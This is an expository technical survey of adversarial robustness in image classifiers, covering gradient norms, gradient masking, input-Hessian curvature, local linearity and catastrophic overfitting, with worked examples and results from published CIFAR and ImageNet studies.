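Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every pixel by 0.01, so the best attack raises the first and third pixels and lowers the second. The loss rises by 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.11. This is 0.01 times the ℓ1 norm of *g*, which is the sum of the absolute derivatives, 11. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best perturbation points along the gradient, and the loss rises by 0.01 times the gradient's Euclidean length of 7, or 0.07. Under an ℓ1 limit, the changes to all three pixels can total at most 0.01. The best attack changes only the third pixel, which has the largest derivative,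 and the loss rises by 0.06.

Each norm on the perturbation therefore has a partner for measuring the gradient, called its dual norm: the largest value of *g*·δ over all perturbations of size 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. For the usual ℓ∞ attack,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

An attacker's changes to the pixels all raise the loss, while the effects of random changes mostly cancel. If the loss's derivatives with respect to the *d* pixel values all have the same size *a*, an attack that changes each value by ε raises the loss by ε*da*. Changing each value by ε in a random direction typically changes the loss by about ε*a*√*d*. A 224 by 224 ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so the attack changes the loss about 388 times as much as random changes do.

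### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

Adversarial training minimizes the loss on attacked inputs. To first order, this loss is the ordinary loss plus ε times the ℓ1 norm of its input gradient, so the training should shrink that gradient. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves this for one-step attacks and training that gives equal weight to each image and its perturbed version. Such training amounts to a gradient penalty with weight ε/2.

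The proof holds only for perturbations small enough that the loss is nearly linear, so they also tested the idea on CIFAR-10. They trained many copies of one small convolutional network with one-step attacks, seven-step PGD or explicit gradient penalties, at various strengths. They measured how often an attack with a radius of 0.5% of the pixel range changed each network's predictions. This frequency was nearly the same for networks with the same average gradient norm, whichever method had trained them.

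This relationship is much tighter than the one Yang and colleagues found for local Lipschitz constants among robust networks. But the radius was about a sixth of the usual 8/255, and the slope of a loss can change less over so short a distance. All the networks also had the same architecture. The experiment shows that slope explains most of the vulnerability to very small perturbations, but it doesn't show that this holds at the standard radius.

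Image size affects the gradient norm too. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that in many newly initialized ReLU networks, each pixel's derivative shrinks as 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of input values. The ℓ1 norm adds up *d* of these derivatives, so it grows as √*d*. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and found that the norm still grew as √*d* after training. PGD training weakened this growth, and at high strength the norm no longer grew as √*d*. Since an ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, its gradient norm in a standard network could be seven times as large from size alone. Comparisons between robust and standard networks should therefore use images of the same size.

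### Multi-step attacks and the Jacobian

PGD computes a new gradient at every step, so PGD training needs a different argument. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) relates PGD training to the Jacobian, the matrix of the logits' derivatives with respect to the pixels.

Each step of a gradient attack includes a forward pass, which computes how the perturbation has changed the logits, and a backward pass, which carries that change back to the pixels. For example, a network's first logit might have slope 1 in pixel A and its second logit slope 3 in pixel B, with all other slopes zero. If the attack starts with equal changes to both pixels, the forward pass turns them into logit changes in the ratio 1 to 3. The backward pass multiplies by the slopes again, giving pixel changes in the ratio 1 to 9. After another round,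 the ratio is 1 to 81. If the attacker rescales the perturbation each time to keep its ℓ2 length fixed, nearly all of it soon goes into pixel B, where it moves the logits most. This procedure is the power method, which finds the direction that a matrix stretches most. The factor by which the matrix stretches that direction is its operator norm.

According to the theorem, PGD adversarial training is equivalent to penalizing the operator norm of the Jacobian at each training image. If the output is also measured in the ℓ∞ norm, this operator norm is the largest ℓ1 norm among the logits' gradients. This extends the one-step argument from the gradient of the loss to the gradients of the logits.

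The theorem has three strict conditions. The whole ball around the image must lie in a region where no ReLU switches on or off, so that the network is exactly linear there. The attack must take infinitely large steps, so in effect each projection keeps only the latest direction and discards the previous position. The attack must also maximize the distance between the logits of the clean and perturbed images, whereas standard PGD training maximizes cross-entropy. The theorem is therefore closer to TRADES, whose inner search also compares the two outputs, than to the method of Mądry and colleagues.

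Roth and colleagues argue that the equivalence holds approximately wherever the Jacobian stays nearly constant. Their adversarially trained networks met this condition throughout the training ball, but their standard networks did not. The equivalence therefore describes the later stages of adversarial training better than the beginning, before training has made the network nearly linear.

They also measured the effect in a seven-layer convolutional network at 200 CIFAR-10 test images and their perturbed versions. Adversarial training greatly reduced the singular values, or stretching factors, of the Jacobian of the last hidden layer (not of the logits). A penalty on the norms of the individual layers, which applies everywhere in input space, left the singular values almost unchanged from the standard network. Adversarial training thus changes the slope near the data, which agrees with Liang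 and Huang's finding that small layer norms are a poor route to robustness.

### Gradient norms on ImageNet

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) measured the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. It compared publicly available standard and robust versions of a ResNet-50 and of two sizes of Swin, a transformer for images. The last two columns of the table split the images by whether the network still classified them correctly after ten PGD steps at a radius of 4/255.

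| Network | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Accuracy, PGD-10 | Mean norm, all images | Mean norm, correct after PGD-10 | Mean norm, wrong after PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.00% | 0.25% | 3013 | 0.030 | 3021 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 34.96% | 39.98% | 56.82 | 11.78 | 86.82 |
| Swin-B, standard | 0.00% | 2.77% | 3892 | 546 | 3983 |
| Swin-B, robust | 56.16% | 59.25% | 37.42 | 10.96 | 75.90 |
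| Swin-L, standard | 0.00% | 2.07% | 2408 | 285.9 | 2453 |
| Swin-L, robust | 59.56% | 61.33% | 33.73 | 7.08 | 75.64 |

The mean norm of the input gradient is 53 times smaller in the robust ResNet-50 than in the standard one, 104 times smaller in Swin-B and 71 times in Swin-L. The robust Swin-L comes within 0.2 points of the best ImageNet model listed on RobustBench, so the effect also occurs in stronger models than the robust ones of 2018 to 2020. Among the three robust networks, the more robust ones have smaller gradients, but they also differ in architecture and size, and three networks are too few to establish a trend.

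The gradient norms behind these averages vary widely from image to image. For a standard Swin-B, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report a mean ℓ2 norm of 28.7 over 3,200 images, with a standard deviation of 93.8. An adversarially trained Swin-B had a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.44. A minority of images with very large gradients probably accounts for much of the standard network's average, so the ratio between the two networks for a typical image may be quite different from 100.

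### Where the first-order formula breaks down

The formula can predict the rise in loss from these norms only if the gradient and ε use the same units. ImageNet networks usually receive normalized pixels, which are computed by subtracting the average value and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.225. A change of 4/255 on the original 0-to-1 scale therefore becomes about 0.070 in the network's input. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues don't state which scale their norms use, but the training objective for their own networks divides ε by 0.225, which suggests that the norms are for normalized pixels.

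On normalized pixels, an attack at 4/255 should raise the average loss by 271 for the standard Swin-B and by 2.6 for the robust one. On the original pixel scale, the increases should be 61 and 0.59. The ratio between the networks is the same on both scales.

Even the lower predicted loss for the standard network, 61, is hardly credible. It would mean that the network gave the correct class a probability below 10⁻²⁶, whereas guessing evenly among the thousand classes gives a loss of only 6.9. With the slope of 3892 on the original scale, a linear prediction would rise by 6.9 within a distance of 0.45/255, less than half of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The slope at the image is a guide to the loss over such tiny distances, but it has little to do with the loss at 4/255, because the gradient will have changed many times within that distance.

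The formula is more reasonable for the robust network, but still not exact. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the gradient norm of an adversarially trained Swin-B increased considerably along the path from clean images to attacked ones, so the first-order figure is probably too low. Curvature determines how much the gradient changes within the ball.

### Loss gradients and logit gradients

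The norms in the table are for the gradient of the loss, and the loss depends on the logits through softmax. Let *z*ₖ be the logit of class *k*, *p*ₖ its probability and *c* the correct class. Then

$$\nabla_x L \;=\; \sum_k \big(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=c]\big)\,\nabla_x z_k \;=\; \sum_{k\ne c} p_k\,\big(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_c\big)$$

The symbol 𝟙[*k*=*c*] is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so each logit's gradient is weighted by the error in that class's probability. If the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, all the errors are close to 0, and so is the loss gradient, even if the logits are steep.

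With two classes, the size of the loss gradient is the slope of the logit gap times the probability the network gives the wrong class. For a correctly classified image with a gap of 2 and a slope of 100, the wrong class has a probability of 0.12, so the loss gradient has size 12. Multiplying all the logits by ten raises the slope to 1,000 but reduces the wrong class's probability to about two billionths, so the loss gradient shrinks to 0.000002. For a misclassified image with a gap of −1 and the same initial slope of 100, the same scaling raises the loss gradient from 73 to about 1,000. Scaling up the logits therefore always increases their local Lipschitz constant, but it can increase or decrease the loss gradient.

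In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the average gradient norm fell on the training images and rose on the test images as training continued. They suggest that away from the training data, networks tend to return to the gradients they had at initialization. Growing logits may also explain the result, because they shrink the loss gradient on images that the network gets right (nearly all the training images) and enlarge it on those it gets wrong. The test loss also rose while the test error was still falling, as one would expect if the network's mistakes were becoming more confident.

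The table also shows more directly that a small loss gradient doesn't guarantee robustness. The standard ResNet-50 withstood ten PGD steps on only 25 images (0.25%), and its mean gradient norm on them was 0.030. The robust ResNet-50 averaged 11.78, almost 400 times as much, on the roughly 4,000 images where it withstood PGD. Yet AutoAttack found an adversarial example for every one of the standard model's 25 images. The model's extreme confidence on those images is the likely reason for the small gradients, though the published averages can't confirm it. The standard Swins don't show the same pattern. Their gradients were smaller than usual where PGD failed, but at 546 and 286 they were still far larger than those of the robust Swins.

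Probability errors also complicate the last two columns for the robust networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that the gradient is much smaller where the attack fails than where it succeeds, for example 10.96 against 75.90 in Swin-B. The columns are consistent with the overall means only if the last column includes images that the network misclassified before any attack. For the robust Swin-B, these make up more than half of the column. The correct class always has a probability below one half on a misclassified image, so the error is large and tends to produce a large loss gradient. The sevenfold difference is therefore not good evidence that gentle slopes protected the images on which the attack failed.

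### How much of the difference confidence can explain

A rough bound shows that confidence cannot account for the main result, the 53-fold difference between the two ResNet-50s. The loss gradient equals the total probability of the wrong classes multiplied by an average of the logit differences' gradients. The robust network misclassifies 36% of the unmodified images, and on each of these the wrong classes have a total probability above one half. Averaged over all images, this probability is therefore at least 0.18. In the standard network it can't exceed 1. Probability errors alone could then make the standard network's gradient at most 5.6 times as large, leaving a factor of more than 9 for the logits. The same calculation leaves a factor of about 12 for Swin-B and 8 for Swin-L. (It treats errors and slopes as unrelated. If steep logits and large errors coincide more often in one network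 than in the other, the factors change.)

On most images, confidence probably has the opposite effect. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust models from RobustBench with standard models of the same architectures. The robust models were generally less confident, even on unmodified images. The exceptions were two architectures that produced low confidence with either kind of training, so confidence depends on more than adversarial training. Most of the models were for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and Grabinski and colleagues considered their ImageNet sample too small to generalize from.

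A robust network's lower confidence makes its loss gradient larger on correctly classified images. If its gradient is still smaller than the standard network's on such an image, the two networks' logit slopes must differ even more than their loss gradients do. On images that both networks misclassify, the standard network's greater confidence makes its loss gradient larger, because its probability errors are closer to 1. Researchers could avoid these effects of confidence by dividing the gradient of the logit gap by the gap itself, the same correction that local Lipschitz constants need.

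### Gradient masking

Extreme confidence can also cause gradient masking, in which the gradients fail to guide an attack to nearby adversarial examples. For example, multiplying a standard network's logits by a thousand after training would leave its accuracy unchanged, but on most correctly classified images the loss gradient would become too small for the computer to represent. PGD on the cross-entropy loss would then stall, and the network would appear robust. An attack on the logit gap would still work, because its gradient doesn't depend on the probability errors.

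Rounding has the same effect. If a network first rounds each pixel to one of 16 levels, a very small change to the input usually does not change the rounded image, so the input gradient is zero almost everywhere. A slightly larger change can still push many pixels to the next level and change the prediction. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues recount that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated the leading defences of this general kind in 2018 by constructing approximate gradients to replace the missing ones.

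Several checks can expose masking, each based on something that should hold if the gradients are informative:

- An attack that uses gradients should do at least as well as one that does not, such as the Square Attack.
- Adversarial examples made on another network should work less well than examples made on the network itself.
- Accuracy should fall to zero as the radius grows, because an attacker with no limit can replace the whole image.
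- Further attack steps, or a different loss function, should eventually stop lowering the accuracy.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked for gradient masking in a Swin-B that they had trained with a penalty on the loss gradient. Masking is an obvious worry here because the training shrinks the gradient that attacks use. The network's accuracy was 54% under PGD with 100 steps and 63.59% on examples transferred from an adversarially trained Swin-B. Its accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the attack radius grew. Doubling the number of steps in the gradient-based parts of AutoAttack raised the attack's success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding attacks with other losses raised it by 0.08. These results make masking an unlikely explanation for the network's 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, though a better attack could still exist.

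A simpler check for masking is to compare accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack. For the adversarially trained networks in the table, accuracy was 1.8 to 5.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. If masking had caused most of their apparent robustness, the gradient-free and logit-based attacks in AutoAttack should have lowered accuracy far more.

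## Curvature and local linearity of the loss

The gradient at an image predicts the loss nearby only if the gradient itself changes little there. Curvature measures how fast the gradient changes. Around test images, a robust model's loss curves far less than a standard model's, which is why a one-step attack does almost as much damage to a robust model as a twenty-step attack. The size of the difference depends heavily on the measure used. For one pair of ImageNet networks, it is more than a millionfold on one measure and about fourteenfold on another.

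### The input Hessian

The loss can bend sharply in one direction and hardly at all in another, so a single number cannot describe its curvature at an image. The input Hessian covers every direction. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

The entry in row *i* and column *j* of the Hessian is the rate at which the loss's derivative with respect to pixel *i* changes as pixel *j* changes. For a CIFAR-10 image, the Hessian has 3,072 rows and columns. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in input space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. If the loss near an image were 3*a*² + 0.01*b*², where *a* and *b* are the changes to two pixels, the eigenvalues would be 6 and 0.02. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the sorted list of eigenvalues the curvature profile.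 The largest absolute value of any eigenvalue is the Hessian's spectral norm (the "Hessian norm" below).

Nobody has to write out all nine million entries. The effect of the Hessian on a direction *z* is the change in the gradient along that direction, so two gradients are enough to estimate it:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)}{h}$$

Standard algorithms can recover the eigenvalues from products like this one.

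In a ReLU network, the step *h* must not be too small. The network is piecewise linear, so every logit has a second derivative of exactly zero within a piece. The logits bend only at the borders between pieces, where the second derivative does not exist. (The loss still curves a little within a piece, because softmax is curved.) For example, a function might have slope 0 up to a distance of 0.001 from the starting point and slope 1 beyond it. Its second derivative at the starting point is 0, as if the function were straight. With *h* = 0.01, the gradient changes from 0 to 1 over the step, so the estimated curvature is 100. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use a finite step for this reason, since an attacker can cross many borders within the allowed radius.

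Another solution is to use a smooth activation function. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) replaced each ReLU with a softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, with a corner so sharp that the network behaved almost like the original.

### Bending relative to slope

Multiplying a function by ten multiplies both its gradient and its Hessian by ten. Robust models have small loss gradients, so a small Hessian norm could simply follow from that, even if the loss were no straighter. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide one by the other and call the result normalized curvature:

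$$C(x) = \frac{\|\nabla^2 L(x)\|_2}{\|\nabla L(x)\|_2 + c_0}$$

The small constant *c*₀ prevents division by zero. The inverse of the normalized curvature, 1/*C*, is roughly the distance over which the gradient can change by as much as its own length. If *C* is 100, the gradient can change this much, and so become useless, within a distance of about 0.01.

Srinivas and colleagues measured all three quantities in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. Adversarial training lowered the average gradient norm from 19.7 to 8.0, the Hessian norm from 6,062 to 501 and the normalized curvature from 271 to 64. The roughly fourfold drop in normalized curvature means that the loss became straighter even relative to its slope. The training was mild, with three attack steps and an ℓ2 radius of 0.1.

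Normalized curvature removes the scale of the loss but not the scale of the logits. Suppose there are two classes and the logit gap is a linear function of the input with slope *s*. If *p* is the probability of the wrong class, the loss gradient has size *sp*, the curvature is *s*²*p*(1 − *p*), and their ratio is *s*(1 − *p*). For a confident, correct prediction, this ratio is nearly *s*, even though the logit gap has no curvature. Multiplying the logits by ten would make the ratio about ten times as large. Some of the fall from 271 to 64 may therefore reflect smaller logit slopes rather than more linear logits.

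The same formula probably explains a result that Srinivas and colleagues did not explain. In their standard network, the gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, but the normalized curvature differed by only about 2.5%. Networks are usually more confident on training images, which makes *p* smaller. A smaller *p* shrinks the gradient and the Hessian by nearly the same factor, so their ratio stays nearly the same.

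### One attack step or twenty

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary ResNet-18 networks on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. They chose fine-tuning over adversarial training from scratch to isolate the effect of the adversarial examples. The examples came from DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network by a linear function and steps to the point where that function's prediction changes.

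The curvature profile of the original networks, averaged over 100 random test images, had a few large eigenvalues, while most were close to zero, so the loss bent strongly in only a few directions. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the large eigenvalues. Cross-sections through the input space also showed that the decision boundaries were flatter and further from the image after fine-tuning.

Accuracy under four attacks on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, shows the practical effect:

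| Attack | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool (ℓ∞ version) | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Fine-tuning shrank the gap between FGSM and twenty-step PGD from 37.8 points to 4.1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues remark that a robust model is, paradoxically, easier to fool in one sense, because a simple attack finds most of its adversarial examples.

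A two-pixel example shows why curvature matters. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most 1, and changing them by *a* and *b* changes the loss by *a* − 0.1*b* + *kab*. Because of the *kab* term, changing one pixel alters the loss's derivative with respect to the other. The Hessian of the loss has eigenvalues *k* and −*k*.

With *k* = 2, the loss has a positive derivative for the first pixel and a slightly negative one for the second, so FGSM moves to (1, −1). The loss there is 0.9 lower than at the start, although the attack was meant to raise it. PGD with steps of 0.25 begins in the same direction, but at (0.25, −0.25) the second pixel's derivative is positive, so PGD starts increasing that pixel. After six steps it reaches (1, 1), where the loss is 2.9 higher than at the start. With *k* = 0.05, the second pixel's derivative stays negative throughout, and both attacks end at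 (1, −1) with a rise of 1.05, which is the true maximum. Recomputing the gradient barely strengthens the attack when the gradient hardly changes inside the ball.

A small gap between weak and strong attacks is good evidence of local linearity only if the strong attack really is strong, since gradient masking could make both attacks fail. The gap can widen again during single-step adversarial training, when catastrophic overfitting destroys the local linearity.

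### A bound on the smallest fooling perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also calculated how much curvature should matter. They considered a two-class problem and assumed that the loss is exactly quadratic near a correctly classified image. Let the loss gap *c* be the increase in loss needed to reach log 2, the threshold for misclassification. Let *g* be the gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (assumed nonnegative) and *u* its eigenvector.

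A perturbation of ℓ2 length *r* can raise the loss by at most ‖*g*‖*r* from the slope and ½ν*r*² from the bending. It can fool the network only if these add up to at least *c*. Solving the quadratic equation gives the shortest length at which that is possible, which is a lower bound on the length *r*\* of the smallest fooling perturbation:

$$r^* \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

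Moving along *u* gives an upper bound. The formula is the same, except that the slope in that direction, |*g*·*u*|, replaces ‖*g*‖. If the gradient points along *u*, the two bounds are equal and give the exact distance.

With a gradient norm of 1, a loss gap of 1 and perfect alignment, the formula gives these distances:

| Curvature ν | Smallest fooling perturbation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/2 |
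| 12 | 1/3 |
| 24 | 1/4 |

How much lowering the curvature increases the distance depends on the starting curvature. When curvature is high, the distance is roughly √(2*c*/ν), so quartering the curvature doubles the distance. Near zero curvature, the distance approaches *c*/‖*g*‖, and only a smaller slope ‖*g*‖ or a larger gap *c* can increase it further.

The averages from CIFAR-100 give a rough idea of how much each change contributes. With a loss gap of 0.5 and perfect alignment, the standard network's slope and curvature imply a distance of 0.010. Adversarial training's lower slope alone would raise this to 0.012, its lower curvature alone would raise it to 0.020, and the two together would raise it to 0.031. By this calculation, curvature matters more than slope, and reducing both adds more distance than the sum of the separate gains. But the distances themselves are far too short, since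 the standard network still classified 37.6% of test images correctly under an attack at radius 0.1, about half of those it got right without an attack. This is probably partly because the steepest images dominate the averages.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the alignment between the gradient and *u* on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It averaged 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards, where 1 is perfect and two random directions would have an alignment of about 0.02. The bounds are reasonably tight after fine-tuning. In the example with ν = 4, the distance is between 0.50 and 0.61 for an alignment of 0.43, and between 0.50 and 0.52 for 0.90.

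An alignment of 0.90 is what we would expect if fine-tuning had removed most of the curvature in the logits and left mainly the curvature from softmax. If the logits were perfectly linear, all the curvature in the loss would come from softmax. With two classes, that curvature would lie entirely along the gradient, so the alignment would be 1. With ten classes, this holds only approximately.

The theorem's weak point is its quadratic approximation. In standard networks, the gradient changes many times within the attack radius, so a single parabola fits the loss poorly. The approximation can fail even when the logits are linear. Suppose the logit gap is 5 and falls by 1 per unit of distance, so the boundary is at distance 5. The loss is flat at first and rises steeply later, but the parabola fitted at the image misses most of that rise and puts the boundary at 13.4. For confident predictions,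 the supposed lower bound can therefore exceed the true margin. The theorem is also stated for ℓ2 perturbations, and converting its guarantee to an ℓ∞ radius can mean dividing by √3072, or about 55.

### Curvature in Swin Transformers

The largest reductions come from ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared a standard Swin-B with one they trained on three-step PGD examples. Swin networks have smooth activation functions, so their Hessians can be computed without finite differences.

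They also measured the local linearity error, which Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2023, using a radius of 4/255. The error is computed from two random points in the ℓ∞ ball around an image and a third random point on the line between them. It is the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the corresponding weighted average of the losses at the two ends. If the loss were linear, the error would be zero. Standard deviations are in brackets.

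| Measure | Standard Swin-B | Adversarially trained Swin-B |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian norm | about 10⁶ (10⁷) | 0.75 (1.71) |
| Normalized curvature | about 10⁴ (10⁵) | 2.17 (1.83) |
| Local linearity error | 3.55 × 10⁻³ (2.69 × 10⁻²) | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ (5.08 × 10⁻⁵) |
| Base-10 logarithm of that error | −4.57 (1.63) | −6.84 (1.48) |

None of the first three quantities can be negative, so a standard deviation ten times the mean implies a few very large values. If 1% of the images had a Hessian norm of 10⁸ and the other 99% had a norm of 1, the mean would be 10⁶ and the standard deviation about 10⁷, as in the table. Then almost every image would have nearly the same Hessian norm in both networks. The averages can't rule this out, so one has to look at the distributions.

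Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues plotted the distributions of normalized curvature on a logarithmic scale and found a shift of more than three orders of magnitude, so the difference doesn't depend on a few outliers. Averaging the logarithms of the linearity error, which limits the influence of a few huge values, also implies a large reduction, by a factor of about 190 for a typical image compared with about 430 for the means. The two networks' error distributions still overlap. If both are roughly bell-shaped on the logarithmic scale, a random image in the standard network has a smaller error than a random image in the robust one about 15% of the time.

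The Hessian norm is more than a million times smaller, while the linearity error is only a few hundred times smaller. The linearity error is also squared. Going by the logarithms, the typical unsquared error fell from about 0.005 to 0.0004, a factor of about 14. The two measures changed by such different amounts partly because they cover different distances and directions. The Hessian norm measures curvature in the most curved direction at a single point. With a Hessian norm of 10⁶, bending alone would raise the loss by 6.9, the loss from random guessing, within an ℓ2 distance of 0.004. Changing every pixel by one brightness level moves the image a distance of 1.5, so curvature this large can describe only tiny wiggles in the loss. The linearity error covers the whole attack radius, but in random directions, where the loss usually bends much less than in the directions an attacker would choose.

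Even the robust Swin's loss isn't guaranteed to be linear over the whole ball. Its normalized curvature of 2.17 means the gradient could change by its own length within a distance of 0.46, while an attack that moves every pixel by 4/255 covers an ℓ2 distance of 6.1. Most of that movement is probably in less curved directions, but the gradient still grows considerably along the attack path, as the previous section noted.

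Curvature away from the image matters for robustness too. The Swin-B that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with a gradient penalty had a Hessian norm of 0.79 and a normalized curvature of 2.15 at the test images, almost the same as the adversarially trained Swin-B. Yet its accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.6%, compared with 56.1% for the adversarially trained network. When they followed 1,000 images along the path of a five-step attack, the curvature of the penalized network rose much faster, and its loss soon overtook that of the adversarially trained network. Its local linearity error was also more than twice as large. Adversarial training acts on the loss throughout the ball, so it more directly influences how the loss behaves away from the image.

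### Are networks too linear?

The finding that robust networks curve less than standard ones seems to contradict an early explanation of adversarial examples. According to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy suggested when they introduced FGSM that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear". If that were the whole problem, a robust network should curve more than a standard one.

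The early explanation and the curvature measurements mostly stop conflicting once slope is separated from curvature. A linear function of many pixels is easy to attack if it is steep, as the early explanation says. If a logit gap has a derivative of 0.01 with respect to each of 3,072 input values, an attacker with a radius of 8/255 can lower it by 0.96. If each derivative is 0.0001, the attacker can lower it by only 0.0096, although the function is just as linear. The curvature measurements are compatible with this because robust networks are both straighter and less steep.

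The attacks on the ResNet-18 suggest that the early linear explanation accounts for much, but not all, of the standard network's vulnerability. FGSM, which relies entirely on the linear approximation, lowered the network's accuracy from 94.9% to 38.0%, fooling it on about three in five of the images it had classified correctly. Twenty steps of PGD fooled it on nearly all the rest, but could have done no better than FGSM if the loss were linear. The linear explanation works better at smaller radii. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that slope explained most of the vulnerability to attacks of 0.5% of the pixel range, about a third of the radius used here.

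A standard network's loss is steep enough for small linear attacks to succeed, and its curvature makes larger attacks more damaging. Removing only the curvature would leave the network vulnerable to small linear attacks. Srinivas and colleagues trained low-curvature networks that had about the same normalized curvature as adversarially trained ones, but their loss was steep and they were barely more robust than standard networks.

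### High curvature in small robust networks

However, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, report that small MNIST networks still had high curvature after PGD training. The networks were fully connected, with two or three layers and sigmoid activations. They calculated upper and lower bounds on each network's curvature, and the bounds were high without an explicit curvature penalty.

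The upper bound is a product of weight norms that holds for every possible input, and like the similar bound on the Lipschitz constant it becomes very loose with depth. A curvature bound guarantees a minimum input margin, and a looser bound guarantees a smaller one. For standard networks with two, three and four layers, the average guaranteed ℓ2 margin was 0.485, 0.069 and 0.0045, although all three had a clean accuracy of about 98.4%. CROWN, an older method that bounds slopes instead, guaranteed 0.284, 0.246 and 0.195 on networks of the same kinds. The four-layer network's true margins therefore averaged at least 0.195, more than forty times the curvature bound's guarantee. A high upper bound is thus a poor measure of how much a network bends near real images.

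The lower bound is stronger evidence because it uses the actual Hessian at test images. For each pair of a correct class and its closest rival, Singla and Feizi took the highest curvature at any test image, then averaged over the pairs. A single extreme image can therefore make a pair's figure large. If 999 images had a curvature of 1 and one had a curvature of 1,000, the figure would be 1,000, although the mean would be about 2. They also measured the curvature of the logit gap, not the loss. This curvature grows with the scale of the logits, and softmax doesn't reduce it on confident predictions. Their result is therefore compatible with a large fall in the average curvature of the loss, but it shows that PGD training doesn't necessarily remove high curvature everywhere, even at test images.

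### Straight paths through representation space

Another line of research also reports lower "curvature" in robust models, but it measures how sharply a model's activations change direction over the frames of a video. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, passed videos through image models and recorded a layer's activations for every frame, which together trace a path. They subtracted each frame's activations from the next frame's to get the direction of each step, and defined curvature as the average angle between consecutive steps. A straight path has a curvature of 0°, and one that turns a right angle at every frame has a curvature of 90°. Earlier research had found that human perception straightens natural videos in this sense.

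Every adversarially trained classifier that Harrington and colleagues tested represented videos as straighter paths at its output layer than its standard counterpart did. Most of them also made the path straighter than it was in the raw pixels, while standard classifiers typically made it more curved. Among ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, those that straightened videos more tended to be more accurate under one of AutoAttack's two PGD variants. Models designed to resist other problems, such as image corruptions or small shifts, did not straighten videos in the same way.

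Path curvature involves neither the loss nor its second derivatives, and the changes between video frames are usually much larger than adversarial perturbations. A network can straighten a path without any change in its Hessian. Suppose three frames lie at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), so that the path turns by 90° in the middle. A layer that keeps only the first coordinate maps the frames to 0, 1 and 2, which is a straight line, while a layer that keeps both coordinates preserves the turn. Both layers are linear, so their second derivatives are zero. The first straightens the path by discarding a feature, so straighter paths in robust models could come from a change in features as easily as from a smoother function.

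## Catastrophic overfitting in single-step adversarial training

Adversarial training can also make the loss much less smooth, which sometimes happens when developers save computation by training on a one-step attack such as FGSM. At first the network becomes more robust and its loss stays nearly linear, as in PGD training. Then the loss suddenly becomes so non-linear that FGSM no longer finds adversarial examples, although PGD finds them around almost every image. Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter identified this failure in 2020 and named it catastrophic overfitting. Researchers can prevent it by penalizing non-linearity and induce it by adding features to the training images, so they can use it to study whether smoothness causes robustness.

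### The course of a collapse

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, using FGSM with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. For most of the run, FGSM was almost as damaging as PGD, with the average loss under PGD at most 5% higher. Around epoch 23, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so the collapse would have looked like an improvement to anyone monitoring only FGSM accuracy.

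Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated this kind of run and saved the weights every 25 batches. The main drop in robustness took only 75 batches. Images with small logit gaps before the collapse tended to lose their robustness first. Weak multi-step attacks also missed the failure. Accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD fooled the network on most images, a clear case of gradient masking.

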